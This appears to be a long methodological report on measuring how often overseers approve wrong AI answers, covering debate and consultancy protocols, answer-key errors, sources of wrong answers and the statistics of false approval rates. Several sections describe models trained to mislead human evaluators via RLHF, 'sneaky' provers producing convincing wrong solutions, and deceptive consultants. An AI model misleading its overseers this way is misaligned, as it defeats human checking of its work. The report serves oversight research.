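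Errors in an answer key had their clearest effect on an oversight experiment in BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* shares two authors with an earlier study that measured a false approval rate of 90% for debate on these tasks, against 30% when the overseer saw only the answer. The two researchers traced the difference to mismatches between the tasks' instructions and their tests. One task asked for a series of dates between two endpoints, including both endpoints. For January 1 to January 10, both debaters wrote programs that produced ten dates, and the overseer approved, but the test required nine. Another test required three files in the same folder to have the same name, which no file system allows.

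When a key like this marks a valid program as wrong, a debater who honestly defends the program and convinces the overseer adds to the count of false approvals. A protocol can therefore score worse because it helps the overseer recognize good work. Running the same debates on corrected tasks would show how much of the 90% this explains.

Elasky and colleagues used the debate transcripts to look for more mismatches, since a task on which two well-argued positions conflict may have unclear instructions or a faulty test. A language model read each transcript with the task and its tests, and flagged problems in 646 tasks (57%). It recorded 552 cases of ambiguous instructions and 358 of faulty tests, which mostly lead researchers to count valid programs as wrong. Another 243 cases involved tests so weak that a trivial program could pass them, which lead researchers to count wrong programs as right.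 Models made most of these judgments, so the totals are less certain than those from OpenAI's human reviews, but the process independently found 9 of 10 faults that users had already reported publicly.

### A procedure for marking and checking

As in the pilot, two experts should work separately and answer each question before they read the model's answer, so that a persuasive but wrong argument does not lead them to put an error in the key. When they mark the model's answers, neither should see the other's marks, the overseer's verdict or any transcript from the protocol. If they mark an answer as wrong, they should give evidence that someone else can check, such as an input on which the program fails.

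A third expert then settles the disagreements. In the example with 1,000 answers, if each of the three experts independently mislabeled 5% of answers, this procedure would leave fewer than 1% mislabeled. The measured false approval rate would fall from 25% to about 12%, close to the true 10%. But experts' mistakes are rarely independent, and the three engineers who reviewed each SWE-bench Verified task still let many bad tests through. Choosing experts with different training helps. A model can also search for errors in the key, but it should not be the overseen model, which may repeat its own mistake in its report. The experts should record their judgments before they read the report, as the engineers did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro.

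The third expert should see the question, the answer and the first two experts' reasons, but not the overseer's verdict or the protocol that produced it. Otherwise, an expert who hopes that debate works may resolve doubtful cases in its favor. The medical part of FindTheFlaws suggests that outside information can influence experts. Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that GPT-4 did poorly on these questions. One clinician then agreed with GPT-4 less often (58%, down from 69%) and with the official key more often (58%, up from 46%). This evidence is weak because the other clinicians' marks barely changed and the later questions were different.

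The third expert should also be able to call an answer undecidable. Leaving these answers out makes the key more reliable, but it removes the questions an overseer is most likely to misjudge. The researchers should report how many they removed, then calculate the false approval rate twice more, once counting all the undecidable answers as right and once counting them all as wrong. If the results differ greatly, the key is too uncertain to give a precise rate. Researchers need other kinds of evidence for questions that no expert can settle.

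Once the overseers have finished, fresh experts should re-examine every apparent false approval. In the example with random errors, they would look at 57 answers and find that 38 were right. Removing those would leave 19 false approvals out of 192 wrong answers, or 10%.

However, checking only these cases would bias the result, because every correction would make the protocol look better. In the drug-interaction example, the 12 hidden false approvals are among 772 approved answers that the key lists as right, so nobody would recheck them. The fresh experts should therefore also receive a random sample of approved answers listed as right, along with samples of rejected answers listed as right and rejected answers listed as wrong. The researchers should shuffle all the cases and remove the original marks and verdicts, so that the experts cannot tell which cases are under suspicion.

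A sample of 100 of the 772 approved answers would have about an 80% chance of including at least one of the 12. Finding just one would suggest that there are about eight among all 772, as many as the false approvals already counted. But the fresh experts will find it only if they don't believe the outdated rule themselves.

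## Choosing the wrong answers that the protocol must catch

An experimenter with a reliable answer key still has to decide where the wrong answers will come from. This choice can change the false approval rate as much as a change of protocol. An overseer who catches most of a model's careless slips may, under the same protocol, approve most of the wrong answers from a model that has learned what people find convincing. A false approval rate is therefore specific to the set of wrong answers used to measure it.

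In principle, a protocol could work on any set of wrong answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a checker sound if it rejects every wrong solution that any model of the same class as the overseen model could produce. A sound checker would have a false approval rate of zero whichever of these wrong solutions the experimenter chose. Kirchner and colleagues don't expect people or models to meet this standard, so they look for a low false approval rate on wrong answers that a limited amount of training has made convincing.

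Experimenters can get wrong answers in four ways. They can assign a model a wrong answer to defend, collect a model's own mistakes, ask people to plant faults in correct work, or train a model to win approval and use the answers it gets wrong.

### Answers assigned to a model

In most consultancy and debate experiments, the researchers choose a wrong answer and tell a model to argue for it. The resulting false approval rate estimates how well the protocol holds up when a model argues for an answer it might never have given on its own. Assigning answers gives researchers plenty of wrong ones to test, even when the model rarely makes mistakes. If half of the assigned answers are wrong, an overseer who always agrees with the model is right only 50% of the time.

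However, as *Confirmation bias* explains, this even split makes it hard to study deference. People who oversee a capable model usually expect it to be right, which may lead them to overlook a mistake. An overseer who knows that half the answers are wrong has less reason to defer, so the experiment may understate the false approval rate in ordinary use. The first study in *Confirmation bias* therefore used questions that its model usually answered correctly, and participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right.

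The model also has to argue well, which the models in the NYU pilots often failed to do. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that stronger consultants win agreement more often. Assigning a model a wrong answer to defend can also overstate the false approval rate, if the model argues better for a wrong answer on request than for its ordinary mistakes.

### A consultant trained to be convincing

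Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposes a harder baseline, in which the model learns to defend its chosen answer as convincingly as possible. The overseer reads the argument and estimates the probability that the answer is right, and that probability is the model's training reward. After training, people accept whichever answer the model chooses.

Roger wanted a method that would work even if the model knew more than the overseer and was trying to mislead them. Let *r* be the probability that the overseer would give the right answer after reading the best argument for it, and let *w* be the probability that they would give the wrong answer after reading the best argument for that one. A model that can predict both numbers gets more reward by defending the right answer whenever *r* is greater than *w*. If *r* is 0.8 and *w* is 0.6, the trained model always defends the right answer.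 If answers were assigned instead, the same model would have to defend the wrong answer half of the time, and an overseer who approves anything above 0.5 would approve that wrong answer every time.

The trained consultant gives a wrong answer only when that answer is easier to defend, so its wrong answers are rare but hard to catch. Suppose the right answer is easier to defend on 180 of 200 questions, and the overseer would approve 20% of arguments for the wrong answer on those questions. On the other 20, the wrong answer is easier to defend, and the overseer would approve 90% of arguments for it.

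| | Wrong answers submitted | False approvals | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned answers, half of them wrong | 100 | 27 | 27% |
| Trained consultant | 20 | 18 | 90% |

The false approval rate more than triples even though fewer wrong answers are approved. Researchers comparing protocols that produce different wrong answers should therefore report false approvals per question asked as well as the false approval rate.

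Roger recommended that debate researchers check whether debate outperforms open consultancy, which is simpler. He argued that open consultancy could beat debate when the overseer's reactions are very noisy and the right answer is only slightly more convincing on average. The result of a single debate is then close to random, but a consultant trained on many such reactions learns which side does better on average and defends the right answer every time. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on QuALITY.

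Akbir Khan, the first author of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, disputed the assumption that right answers are easier to defend in consultancy. He said he could argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational, and a non-expert who saw only one argument might accept it. In a debate, the overseer would have to compare the two. Where the wrong answer is easier to defend, a deceptive model would choose it every time, but a model that is assigned its answers would defend the right one half of the time. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable models, but he thought that experiments would have to show when and on which tasks this begins to matter.

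In another reply to Roger, a researcher who had used assigned answers defended them as a way to compare protocols. If a model is right 90% of the time, people can reach 90% accuracy by accepting every answer it gives. Starting from an even split between right and wrong answers makes it easier to see how much information the protocol adds. This is a good reason to use assigned answers when comparing two protocols, but the resulting false approval rate does not predict the rate in real use.

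Few experiments with "open consultancy" test Roger's version. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and *Confirmation bias* both use the term for a model that picks its own answer but has not been specially trained to be convincing. Both papers found even this weaker baseline hard to beat reliably.

### The model's own mistakes

To find out how many errors go undetected when people use a particular model, researchers should test the protocol on errors the model makes by itself. A good model makes few, but researchers can collect more by asking each question many times. In their study of grade-school mathematics, Kirchner and colleagues generated 128 solutions to each problem and tried to select one right and one wrong solution from each version of the model. They left out around a third of the problems for each version because all 128 solutions were right or all were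 wrong.

Repeated sampling changes what the false approval rate measures. Suppose a model makes a particular mistake in 40% of its attempts at one problem and a different mistake in one of 128 attempts at another. If the experiment includes each mistake once, they count equally, although users would encounter the first about 50 times as often. To estimate the false approval rate in everyday use, researchers should weight each wrong answer by how often the model produces it.

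The questions a model gets wrong may also be unusually hard for the overseer. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to reach correct answers and found that its solutions became harder for people to judge, especially on problems the model could not solve reliably. Errors in the answer key also tend to be more common among these questions, as the audits in the previous section showed. Researchers should therefore measure the false approval rate for a model's own mistakes against a key that experts have checked with particular care, and they have to measure it again when the model changes.

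### Faults that people plant

When people plant faults in correct work, the researchers know what is wrong and where. They can create as many wrong answers as they need and test whether the overseer approves the correct original of each. Specialists wrote flawed science solutions for FindTheFlaws this way. The false approval rate then estimates how well a protocol catches the kinds of fault that those people thought of and could hide.

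In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) tested critic models on inserted and naturally occurring bugs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written code and described each one so that the researchers could check whether a critic found it. The natural bugs came from code in which an earlier reviewer had noticed a mistake. On natural bugs, people preferred the critics' reports to those of human reviewers in 63% of comparisons. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted bugs differ from the errors that models usually make.

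Both sets are incomplete for measuring false approvals. The planted bugs may be too artificial, and the natural set contains only bugs that a reviewer had already noticed. A protocol could do well on both sets and still let through the bugs that cause most false approvals in practice. To add bugs that reviewers missed, researchers can have experts more thoroughly examine a random sample of the code that reviewers approved.

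### Answers from a model trained to win approval

Models that people use have usually had some reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is training that uses human ratings as rewards. This can change which mistakes the models make and how convincing they are. Collecting enough ratings is expensive, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them.

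*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how this kind of training affects false approvals, using small models of about 7 billion parameters each. In the QuALITY task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote programs for problems from the APPS dataset, and a program counted as right if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

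Wen and colleagues trained the QuALITY model in two ways, once with a task-specific reward model built from people's judgments of arguments about these stories, and once with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different chatbots. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This rule stood in for human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as that between two people's verdicts (0.63).

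The overseers were 35 fluent English readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. The readers could consult the story, and the students could run the programs on their own tests. The overseers didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers and dropped those who did poorly in a practice phase, including readers who blindly agreed with the model. With less screening, false approval rates might have been even higher.

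The overseers stated their confidence that each answer was right. Wen and colleagues counted 75% or 100% as approval and "unsure" as rejection. They sampled 250 questions per dataset, but compared false approvals only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | False approval rate before | False approval rate after | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
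|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The false approval rate rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. Training barely improved the models' correctness, yet people approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of their answers overall. The overseers did not reduce their effort. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent 558 seconds on the trained model's programs, up from 540.

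The rise also occurred among most evaluators, with between 71% and 90% making more errors on the trained model's answers, depending on the task and reward. The evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten evaluators and the increase in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049).

### Why both models had to be wrong

Training can change which questions a model gets wrong, which alone can change the false approval rate. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, 50 to easy questions and 50 to hard ones. The overseer approves 5 of the wrong answers to easy questions and 25 of the wrong answers to hard ones, a false approval rate of 30%. Training then corrects all the mistakes on easy questions and leaves every other answer unchanged. The overseer still approves 25 wrong answers, but now out of 50, so the rate rises to 50% even though no answer has become more convincing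 and fewer errors get through. Comparing only the 50 questions that the model got wrong both times gives a rate of 50% before and after training.

This comparison works especially well for QuALITY because each question had only one wrong option. When both models were wrong, they had chosen the same answer, and only their arguments differed. The programming comparison also uses the same problem for both models, but two wrong programs can fail in different ways.

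The shared subset leaves out the mistakes that training corrected and the new ones it introduced. The new ones matter because a model may have changed from a right answer to a wrong one that earned a higher reward. Stable overall accuracy does not rule this out, since new mistakes can replace old ones in equal numbers. Wen and colleagues sampled 50 questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. They included these questions in the overall error rates but not in the false approval rates.

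The subset is also fairly small. The other 200 questions in each comparison were a balanced mix of ones both models got right and ones both got wrong, so each false approval rate depends on about 100 questions. The subset contains only questions hard enough that both models failed, so its rates may not apply to all the mistakes either model makes. The starting model was the same for both kinds of QuALITY training, but its measured rate was 41.0% in one comparison and 46.7% in the other. Different questions, different evaluators or chance could explain that gap.

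### Whether ordinary training would have the same effect

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward and tested them on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false approval rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards, which suggests that those rewards caused most of the original increase. On QuALITY, however, this training did not improve the model's explanations, and unconvincing explanations led many evaluators to answer "unsure", which counted as a rejection. Part of the difference may therefore come from weaker arguments rather than better judgment by evaluators.

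In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later questioned how typical the flawed training was. They accept that training for human approval can encourage misleading answers, but they found that the QuALITY model was given only a short opening section of each story during training. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could not check whether an argument was true.

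When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward, each of their models gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions. If the original model did the same, its wrong answers were more like assigned answers than ordinary mistakes, because it argued for an option it had not chosen on the evidence.

They then gave the complete story to both the model and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but it no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but it cannot fully explain the original result, although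 Chandna and colleagues' summary attributes that result entirely to the missing text.

The corrected training also fits Roger's argument. The model chose an answer and earned a reward for defending it convincingly, much as in open consultancy. With the story available, this training made the model choose the right answer more often. But the reward came from a model, so the result does not show that a human overseer with limited time would have the same effect.

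*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they deliberately hid the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that popular training software often shortens inputs. These are reasonable grounds for studying such conditions, but the original paper called its training standard and mentioned neither restriction. Many developers would try to avoid a setup in which the model usually cannot know the answer.

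The programming experiment had a milder form of the problem. About a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the model's input limit, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect on programming. They did not repeat the human evaluation for either task, so nobody has shown that the published false approval rates are wrong for the answers people judged. The dispute is about whether normal RLHF would produce similar answers.

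### Training a model to be easy or hard to check

Kirchner and colleagues trained one model in two roles, using mathematics problems with known answers. In its helpful role, the model earned rewards for correct solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, rated as convincing. In its "sneaky" role, it earned rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as convincing. They repeated this over several rounds, each time retraining the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds.

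In the main human study, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and half of the solutions were correct. The researchers excluded four people whose verdicts were no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgments. Over the rounds, people became better at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, they judged them as accurately as solutions from the starting model, although the trained model solved many more problems. A model trained only for correct answers solved still more problems, but its solutions became much harder for people to judge.

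Kirchner and colleagues report accuracy, which falls both when people approve wrong solutions and when they reject right ones that they cannot follow. Their results therefore don't show how much of the drop in accuracy after correctness-only training came from false approvals. This means they don't necessarily conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that training for correctness raised false approvals only a little.

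The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is weaker and comes from a pilot in which ten people had a minute to judge each solution. They labeled a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but that share fell in later rounds. Since the model was rewarded for wrong solutions in the sneaky role, the decline probably means more false approvals. However, the participants judged the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have caused some of the decline, and practice could have hidden part of a larger one. A random order would have avoided this problem. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed.

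They also counted how many training steps a new model needed before the verifier scored its wrong solutions as highly as right ones, which is another useful measurement. The number generally rose over the rounds, so the verifier became harder to fool, although some verifiers still failed eventually. A single false approval rate cannot show how quickly a model learns to fool an overseer, because two overseers may have the same rate at the start of training and very different rates later.

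### Reporting a rate for each source

An experiment can use several sources of wrong answers if the researchers label each answer with its source and calculate a false approval rate for each source. Suppose a protocol approves 20% of planted errors and 60% of wrong answers from a model trained for approval. A test with 80 planted errors and 20 wrong answers from the trained model gives a combined rate of 28%. A test with 20 planted errors and 80 wrong answers from the trained model gives 52%, although the protocol's rate for each source is the same in both tests.

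An overseer that catches wrong answers from one source may miss those from another. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It worked well on flawed programs from a model that other researchers had trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on wrong programs from the model trained for approval. Human overseers might not show the same pattern, but the result is a reason to test each source separately.

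To compare sources of wrong answers fairly, researchers should use the same questions where they can and avoid telling overseers where an answer came from. Overseers should also get the same information about how often the model is right, since a warning that half the answers are wrong may by itself lower the false approval rate. If only one source supplies wrong answers to the hardest questions, researchers should report results for the shared questions as well as for the full set.

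The most useful source of wrong answers depends on how people will use the protocol. For everyday use of a fixed model, the model's own mistakes should count most, weighted by how often they occur. Planted faults are useful for finding which kinds of error the overseer misses. If the verdicts will be used as training rewards, researchers need wrong answers from a model trained on those verdicts or on a close imitation of them, and should measure the false approval rate at several points during training.

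Experimenters should also record what the reward model could see, whether the trained model had enough information to answer, and how its accuracy changed. Checking a few of the QuALITY model's training examples would have revealed that the stories had been shortened, before anyone attributed its wrong answers to ordinary RLHF.

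## Calculating the false approval rate

The false approval rate is the number of false approvals divided by the number of wrong answers. To calculate it, researchers first need a rule for what counts as an approval. Once they have the rate, they need to estimate how much chance could have affected it and work out what it implies for someone who relies on an approved answer.

### From confidence to approval

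Suppose ten overseers in a consultancy experiment each judge 100 of a model's answers, 20 of which are wrong. Together they judge 200 wrong answers and 800 right ones. For each answer, they rate their confidence that it is right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The researchers pick a threshold and count an answer as approved if the overseer's confidence is at or above it. Wen and colleagues used a threshold of 75%.

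| Approve at | Wrong answers approved | Right answers approved | False approval rate | True approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 50 of 200 | 776 of 800 | 25% | 97% |
| 75% or more | 20 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 10% | 90% |
| 100% | 6 of 200 | 480 of 800 | 3% | 60% |

Raising the threshold from 75% to 100% prevents 14 false approvals and adds 240 false rejections. With a fixed set of confidence scores, a higher threshold can only lower the approval rates for right and wrong answers or leave them unchanged. To reduce both kinds of error, the overseers have to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *AutoRefine* (2026), a study of models that judge code changes, improved a judge's instructions, then tried to get the same result from the original judge by moving its threshold. The original judge then caught about as many bad changes as the improved one, but it rejected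 20% of the good changes, compared with 5% for the improved judge.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each type of error does. If a false approval does *C* times as much harm as a false rejection, the overseer should approve an answer when the probability that it is right exceeds *C*/(*C* + 1). If a false approval is nine times as harmful, for example, the threshold is 90%. This rule assumes that confidence is calibrated, so that answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. People are often overconfident, as they were in the 2022 experiment, and researchers should then base the threshold on the error rates they observe in a pilot.

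A threshold that works on one set of answers may fail on another. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested a model that scored clinical notes out of ten and rejected any note that scored below ten. In the test sets, 90–98% of the clean notes scored ten. Among real notes with no known errors, only 56% did, so the rule rejected 44% of them. Rejecting only notes that scored below 8 cut these false rejections to about 5%, but the model then detected only 32% of the real errors, so its false approval rate was about 68%.

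Pooling several kinds of task can hide this problem. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a model that looks for undesirable behavior by AI systems. The model's probabilities were well calibrated across all its benchmarks combined, but within a typical benchmark its average probability missed the actual share of bad cases by about 12 percentage points. Researchers should therefore set the threshold on pilot questions of the same kind as those in the main experiment, and fix it before they see the main results. They should also publish the error rates at every confidence level, so that readers who weigh the errors differently can choose their own threshold.

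### The uncertainty around a rate

At the 75% threshold, the overseers approved 20 of 200 wrong answers, or 10%. Another 200 wrong answers from the same model would probably have given a slightly different figure. Researchers usually express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The simplest interval is *F* ± 1.96√(*F*(1 − *F*)/*n*), where *F* is the measured false approval rate and *n* is the number of wrong answers. Here it runs from 5.8% to 14.2%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of interval for tests of language models, but it works poorly on small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which simple 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.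 When an experiment finds no false approvals, the simple interval has zero width, as if the experiment had proved the rate to be exactly zero.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for samples below a few hundred. The limits of the Wilson interval are:

[*F* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*F*(1 − *F*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. The terms with *z*² move the middle of the interval towards 50% and keep its width above zero. Their effect gets smaller as *n* grows. For 20 approvals among 200 wrong answers, the interval runs from 6.6% to 14.9%.

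The 800 right answers don't narrow this interval, because *n* counts only wrong answers. In the first section's example, the 40% rate came from only 10 wrong answers, so its interval runs from 17% to 69%.

Researchers can calculate how many wrong answers an experiment needs from the precision they want. Measuring a rate near 10% to within *d* with 95% confidence takes about 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9/*d*² wrong answers, or about 384 for a margin of three percentage points. The confidence interval reflects only chance, so even a very narrow one can miss the true rate if the answer key contains mistakes.

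### When no wrong answer gets through

Suppose overseers reject all 100 of the wrong answers they see. If the underlying false approval rate were *F*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *F*)¹⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when *F* is about 3%, so we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3%. In general, zero false approvals among *n* wrong answers gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

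Under this rule, demonstrating a very low rate takes a lot of work. A bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 wrong answers with no false approvals. If the model errs on one question in ten, the researchers need about 30,000 questions to get that many wrong answers. At three minutes per verdict, the overseers would spend 150 hours on the wrong answers alone. One false approval would raise the requirement to about 4,700 wrong answers.

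A similar calculation works for approved answers. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026), a group of cases must have at least 73 accepted cases and no errors among them to pass the stricter of two statistical standards. If all 73 are right, the Wilson formula gives a lower limit of 95% on the share of accepted answers that are right. This limits error among approvals to about 5%, but the false approval rate could still be high if the model rarely gave wrong answers.

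The rule of three also assumes that the verdicts are independent and that the experts would have recognized every error. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, found no errors among 178 claims from an AI code-review system. The standard calculation gives an upper bound of about 2%, but Kwon declined to treat it as a limit on the real error rate because neither assumption held.

### Repeated verdicts by the same person

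The ten overseers in the example each judged 20 wrong answers. If one of them is easily persuaded, that person may contribute many of the 20 false approvals, and a different group of ten people might have produced far fewer. The 200 verdicts therefore contain less information than one verdict each from 200 people.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how much verdicts by the same person resemble each other. It is 0 when the overseers differ only by chance and 1 when each person gives the same verdict on every wrong answer. If every overseer gives *m* verdicts and there are *N* verdicts in total, they are worth about

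*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent verdicts. With 200 verdicts, 20 per person and a correlation of 0.1, this is 200/2.9, or about 69. Using 69 in the Wilson formula instead of 200 widens the interval from 6.6–14.9% to 4.9–19.3%.

Even a correlation of 0.1 represents substantial differences between overseers. If the average false approval rate is 10%, their individual rates have a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points. Some would approve almost no wrong answers, while others would approve a quarter of them.

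Recruiting more people helps much more than asking the same people for more verdicts. If the ten overseers each judged 100 wrong answers, their 1,000 verdicts would be equivalent to only about 92 independent ones, and further verdicts from the same ten could never raise that figure above 100. But 100 people who each judged two wrong answers would give the equivalent of 182 independent verdicts. With the same correction, a planned study that needs 384 independent verdicts on wrong answers for a margin of three points would need about 1,114 verdicts if each person judges 20, and therefore 56 people.

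Questions can form groups too, for instance when several concern the same story or several overseers judge the same wrong answer. Miller's formula for the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance, handles groups of unequal size. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40–60% too small. Ignoring the repeated verdicts in the example would make the standard error about 41% too small.

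Ten overseers are too few to estimate the correlation ρ precisely, so researchers should show how much the result depends on it. The 200 verdicts carry as much information as about 103 independent ones if ρ is 0.05, and about 42 if it is 0.2. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for grouped data gives unreliable intervals in small samples. They prefer a Bayesian model that estimates a separate rate for each group along with the overall rate.

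### From the rate to the error among approvals

Bayes' rule gives the error among approvals, or the probability that an approved answer is wrong, from the false approval rate *F*, the true approval rate *T* and the wrong-answer share *w*:

error among approvals = *wF* / [*wF* + (1 − *w*)*T*]

The numerator is the share of all answers that are both wrong and approved, and the denominator is the share of all answers that are approved. With a false approval rate of 10% and a true approval rate of 90%, the results are:

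| Wrong-answer share | Error among approvals |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 10% |

The share of wrong answers used in the calculation should come from the setting where people will use the protocol. Many experiments assign wrong answers half of the time, so the fraction of approved answers that are wrong in those experiments would greatly overstate the risk from a model that errs on one question in twenty. The calculation also assumes that the approval rates for correct and wrong answers stay the same in the new setting, but they may change if overseers there defer more to the model.

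Uncertainty in the false approval rate makes the share of approved answers that are wrong uncertain too. If 20% of all answers are wrong and the interval for the false approval rate is 4.9% to 19.3%, between about 1.3% and 5.1% of approved answers are wrong. Including the uncertainty in the true approval rate would widen this range.

If the wrong-answer share in use is unknown, researchers can estimate it from *A*, the share of all answers that the protocol approves. Rearranging *A* = *wF* + (1 − *w*)*T* gives *w* = (*T* − *A*)/(*T* − *F*). If a protocol with the rates above approves 74% of answers, the estimated wrong-answer share is 20%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit when an imperfect judge marks most of the answers. The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the rates. If *T* were 85% instead of 90%,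 the estimate would drop from 20% to about 15%.

### When experts check mainly rejected answers

Experts are expensive, so researchers may ask them to check mainly the answers that the protocol flagged as wrong. This hides false approvals, which are wrong answers that the protocol didn't flag. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study a system of this kind, in which one model decides whether another's answer needs a fuller check. They call an unflagged wrong answer a silent failure. Counting errors only from the records of the fuller checks would miss every silent failure.

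Suppose a protocol flags 150 of 1,000 answers and approves the other 850. Experts check all 150 flagged answers and find that 90 are wrong. They also check a random 10% of the approved answers, or 85, and find 3 wrong. Scaling up from that sample, there are probably about 30 wrong answers among all 850. That makes about 120 wrong answers in total, so the false approval rate is about 30/120, or 25%. Dividing the 3 by the 93 wrong answers the experts found would give only about 3%, which is too low because the experts checked every flagged answer but only a tenth of the approved ones.

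In general, each wrong answer that the experts find should count as 1/*q* wrong answers, where *q* is the probability that the experts would check it. If they find *a* wrong answers among the approved ones and *r* among the flagged ones, then:

*F* = (*a*/*q*ₐ) / (*a*/*q*ₐ + *r*/*q*ᵣ)

In the example, *q*ₐ is 0.1 and *q*ᵣ is 1. The true approval rate needs the same correction. Among the answers the experts checked, 142 were right and the protocol had approved 82 of those, or 58%. Weighting changes this to 820 of 880, or 93%.

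Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which most patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy but few of those with a normal scan do. The scan appears to detect 91% of cancers, but the corrected figure is 57%. The correction depends heavily on how many missed cancers those few biopsies find. If biopsies of 40 patients with normal scans find two cancers, the corrected detection rate is 77%, and if they find one, it is 87%.

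The weighted rate of 25% is similarly uncertain. The experts found 3 wrong answers in a random sample of 85 approved answers, so the full set of 850 could plausibly contain anywhere from about 10 to 84, which would put the false approval rate between 10% and 48%. Even if they had found none, by the rule of three there could still be about 30 wrong answers in the full set, and the rate could be as high as 25%. Since nearly all this uncertainty comes from the approved answers, researchers with a limited budget should check fewer flagged answers and more approved ones.

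The sample must be random, or at least each answer must have a known probability of being selected. If experts choose approved answers that look suspicious, we can't tell how many unchecked answers each one represents. Experts should also check flagged and approved answers equally thoroughly. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a diagnostic test looks more accurate than it is if positive results are checked with a better reference test than negative ones. The same happens here if experts spend an hour on each flagged answer and five minutes on each approved one.

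### Comparing protocols on the same answers

Some wrong answers are easy to spot under any protocol, while others fool almost everyone. If two protocols are tested on different answers, one may do better only because its wrong answers were easier to spot. Testing both on the same answers rules this out.

Suppose overseers see the same 200 wrong answers in consultancy and in debate. They approve 20 in consultancy and 10 in debate:

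| | Approved in debate | Rejected in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in consultancy | 8 | 12 |
| Rejected in consultancy | 2 | 178 |

The false approval rates are 10% and 5%. If the two sets of verdicts are treated as unrelated, the interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 10.1 percentage points, so debate might have made no difference. The paired analysis uses only the 14 answers on which the protocols disagreed. If *b* is the number approved only in consultancy and *c* the number approved only in debate, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. This gives an interval of 1.4 to 8.6 points, which excludes zero. The corresponding significance test, McNemar's test, calculates the probability that 14 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 2, which is about 1.3%.

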